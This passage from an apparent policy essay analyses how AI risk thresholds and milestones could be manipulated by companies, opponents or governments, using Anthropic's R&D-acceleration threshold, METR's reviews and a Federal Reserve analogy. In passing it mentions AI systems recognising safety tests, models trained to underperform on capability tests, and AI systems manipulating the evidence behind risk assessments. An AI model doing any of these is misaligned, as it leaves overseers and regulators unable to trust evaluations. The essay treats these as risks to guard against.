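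In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

With a threshold of two, the choice of method can decide the result. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that wanted to be under the threshold could find a credible analysis that put it there, and a critic could find one that put it over.

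Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn, while it was preparing to go public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November, it admitted that it had already missed one in this way, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and the next day Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

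A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the general trend. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The news appeared in a legal document for investors, where a company can be liable for misleading statements. That liability may have made Anthropic more careful, which would fit the incentive model, although METR's findings could also explain the timing.

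Anthropic's policy applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling, so Anthropic could act on a forecast. That makes sense for a threshold that starts safeguards, because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is already done. The same rule would be dangerous for a milestone that ends a risk budget, because a company could declare that it expected to solve alignment soon, and the limits would lapse before anyone had solved it.

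METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and a regulator should want to keep such details from spreading. But because of the redactions, the public cannot check either the August verdict or the November one.

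Anthropic has since acted against its short-term commercial interest. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists July's version as the latest (Anthropic, 2026), so the company has not softened the criteria since it met them. However, a company that pauses general release can still use its new models internally, and internal use is what speeds up AI research.

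### The Federal Reserve drops a number

Central bankers have also abandoned a numerical threshold just before reaching it. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve promised to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent and the Fed expected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent. It stressed that rates would not rise automatically when unemployment fell to that level.

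Unemployment fell faster than the Fed had expected, partly because many people had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. In March 2014, with the latest figure at 6.7 percent, the Fed dropped the 6.5 percent threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. Unemployment fell below the old threshold the next month, but the Fed didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent. One policymaker, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new wording, partly out of concern for the Fed's credibility.

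The Fed had a good reason to change course. It cared whether people could find work, and the unemployment rate had become a worse measure of that. Anyone could check its reasoning against published statistics, and the Fed did not profit from the change. It also reached the threshold without breaking its promise, because it had promised only a minimum. A certifier's safety test could likewise become a worse measure if AI systems learned to pass it without getting safer.

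### Justified revision and manipulation

Suspicious timing is weak evidence of manipulation, because people often discover what is wrong with a criterion only when they are about to apply it. The Fed's change and Anthropic's change of May 2025 both came just before the old wording would have mattered. Stronger evidence comes from who gains from a change and whether outsiders can check the reason for it. The Fed had little to gain from its change, and outsiders could check its reason. Anthropic gained from the narrower security standard, and outsiders could see the new wording but could not check whether the company would have met the old standard.

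A company could remove much of the suspicion by publishing its results under both the old and new criteria. For example, Anthropic could have said in April whether its researchers were already twice as productive. If the old criterion was bad, the company should be able to explain why the result under it doesn't matter.

Never revising a requirement has its own dangers. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says a main goal was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards. A company has less reason to hurry if it can rewrite a requirement it is going to miss, but a requirement that nobody intends to keep doesn't create urgency either. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints, but fears that competitors will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken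 their own commitments.

Opponents of AI development can manipulate the criteria too, by making them stricter whenever someone is about to meet them. A company that has fallen behind might do this to hold back the leader. A government with a veto might do it to win a concession on another issue. Some people would object to the technology even if it were safe, and they might ask for one more test because that is easier to defend than a ban.

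Suppose a milestone takes five years to reach on average, but each time somebody reaches it, opponents have an even chance of replacing it with another that takes five more years on average. The expected wait doubles to ten years. If opponents succeed four times in five, the expected wait is 25 years. To keep to a 10 percent risk budget on average, a regulator would have to cut the companies' annual allowance from 2.22 percent to 1.11 percent in the first case and 0.44 percent in the second. The companies would then have less reason to pay for the safety research, because reaching the milestone would probably not free them from the limit.

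Some demands for stricter criteria are justified. If researchers find that a system can recognise a safety test, the certifier should not accept a pass on that test just because the law names it. Anyone who asks for a change should have to identify a specific fault and describe the evidence that would resolve it. Someone who cannot name any result that would be good enough is in effect asking for a permanent ban, and should argue for one openly.

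### Certifiers who don't depend on the company

A regulator can take the decision away from anyone who profits from it. METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what independence involves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

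METR had worked under worse terms in an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether, though it did not, and METR kept all its conclusions. In the later assessment, METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees don't hold the company's stock directly, the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers.

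But METR still depends on companies for access. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have given it access and free use of their models. That gives it a reason to avoid offending them, though its criticism of the August report suggests that it can resist this pressure. A certifier for a risk budget should have a legal right of access and get its money from a levy on the whole industry.

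An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for a random half of the factories to receive auditors chosen by lot, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Spot checks are harder for AI risk, because nobody can check an estimate of the probability of catastrophe by measuring it again. They would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a system passed a test.

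The median of several assessors' estimates would be harder to influence than the weighted average that the AI Futures Project proposes. Suppose five assessors each think a company runs a risk of 1.2 percent a month, and the limit is 1 percent. If the company persuades one of them to report zero, the average falls to 0.96 percent and the company passes, while the median stays at 1.2 percent. The company would have to persuade three of the five to lower the median. A median doesn't help if all five face the same pressure, for instance because they hope to work in the industry later.

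Governments can also apply pressure. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they disliked. A government that feared losing a race could also demand low estimates. AI systems may eventually have an interest in the result too. Anthropic notes in its policy that these systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence.

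A certifier free from all these pressures may still be too cautious. The public would blame the certifier for approving a system that caused an accident, but would rarely notice a year of unnecessary delay. Requiring the certifier to publish reasons for every refusal and to accept new evidence within a fixed time would reduce this problem.

### Criteria fixed in advance

If legislators write the criteria before anyone knows the results, neither companies nor their opponents can fit them to a particular system. Anthropic already does something similar with the goals in its safety roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays for finding them, stated how it would judge success, and set a target date of 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing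 an automated system's results with the outsiders'.

Choosing the comparison in advance is much better than choosing it afterward. But Anthropic wrote the criterion, ran the comparison and decided whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves room for judgement. It had little reason to cheat, because a company that misses a roadmap goal suffers only some embarrassment. If the same declaration had ended a risk budget, it would have been worth billions of dollars to Anthropic.

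Fixed criteria are hardest to write for the most important systems. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show whether a company has crossed a threshold. A test known in advance is also easier to game. The AI Futures Project worries that companies will train their models to underperform on capability tests, and it suggests keeping some test questions private. Legislators could therefore set the acceptable error rate and the number of attempts, name the certifier, and let the certifier choose secret questions later. They would have to trust the certifier to choose well, but companies and campaigners would have less to bargain over.

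### A waiting period

A rule can also require a delay between the declaration of a milestone and the end of the limits. RBC's *Глава Anthropic предложил меры по сдерживанию темпов развития ИИ* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a related measure, a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model.

Suppose reviewers take six months on average to discover that a declaration is false, with the same chance of discovery every day. They would catch 28 percent of false declarations within 60 days, 39 percent within 90 days and 86 percent within a year. A company caught during the waiting period would pay the penalty without having gained anything. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait would reduce the penalty needed to deter the company from $10 billion to about $4.6 billion, even if regulators never caught anyone afterward. The waiting period would also prevent some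 of the catastrophes that no penalty could deter.

Reviewers need to see the evidence during the waiting period. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and it had far more access than most outsiders would get. If a company redacted most of the evidence and nobody else could examine it, the wait would achieve little. Waiting also does harm when the declaration is true, because people go without the benefits of the new system and any dangerous systems already running continue to add risk.

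### Changes that apply only to later budgets

Legislators could let anyone propose new criteria at any time, but apply them only to the next budget. A company about to miss a criterion would then gain nothing immediate by weakening it, and an opponent could not make it stricter at the last moment. Similarly, under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, members of Congress can vote to change their pay, but the change takes effect only after the next House election.

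The rule would be too rigid for criteria that are still improving. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by early July. If it had been bound to the previous version for the whole year, it could not have used the April clarification or the trustees' new power over reviewers until 2027. A mistake in the criteria could last the full term of a ten-year budget.

One compromise is to make easier criteria always wait for the next budget, while letting harder ones apply at once, but only if an independent body publishes a specific fault in the old ones, such as proof that a system could evade a test. This favours caution, and determined opponents would probably use the exception as often as they could. Limiting how many times anyone could invoke it in one budget would protect companies from repeated new demands, but could leave a real fault uncorrected.

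Companies could also get around the rule by persuading legislators to close the current budget and open another with easier criteria, so a new budget should begin only after the old one has ended on its original terms. As with an end date, a treaty would probably protect that requirement better than a national law.
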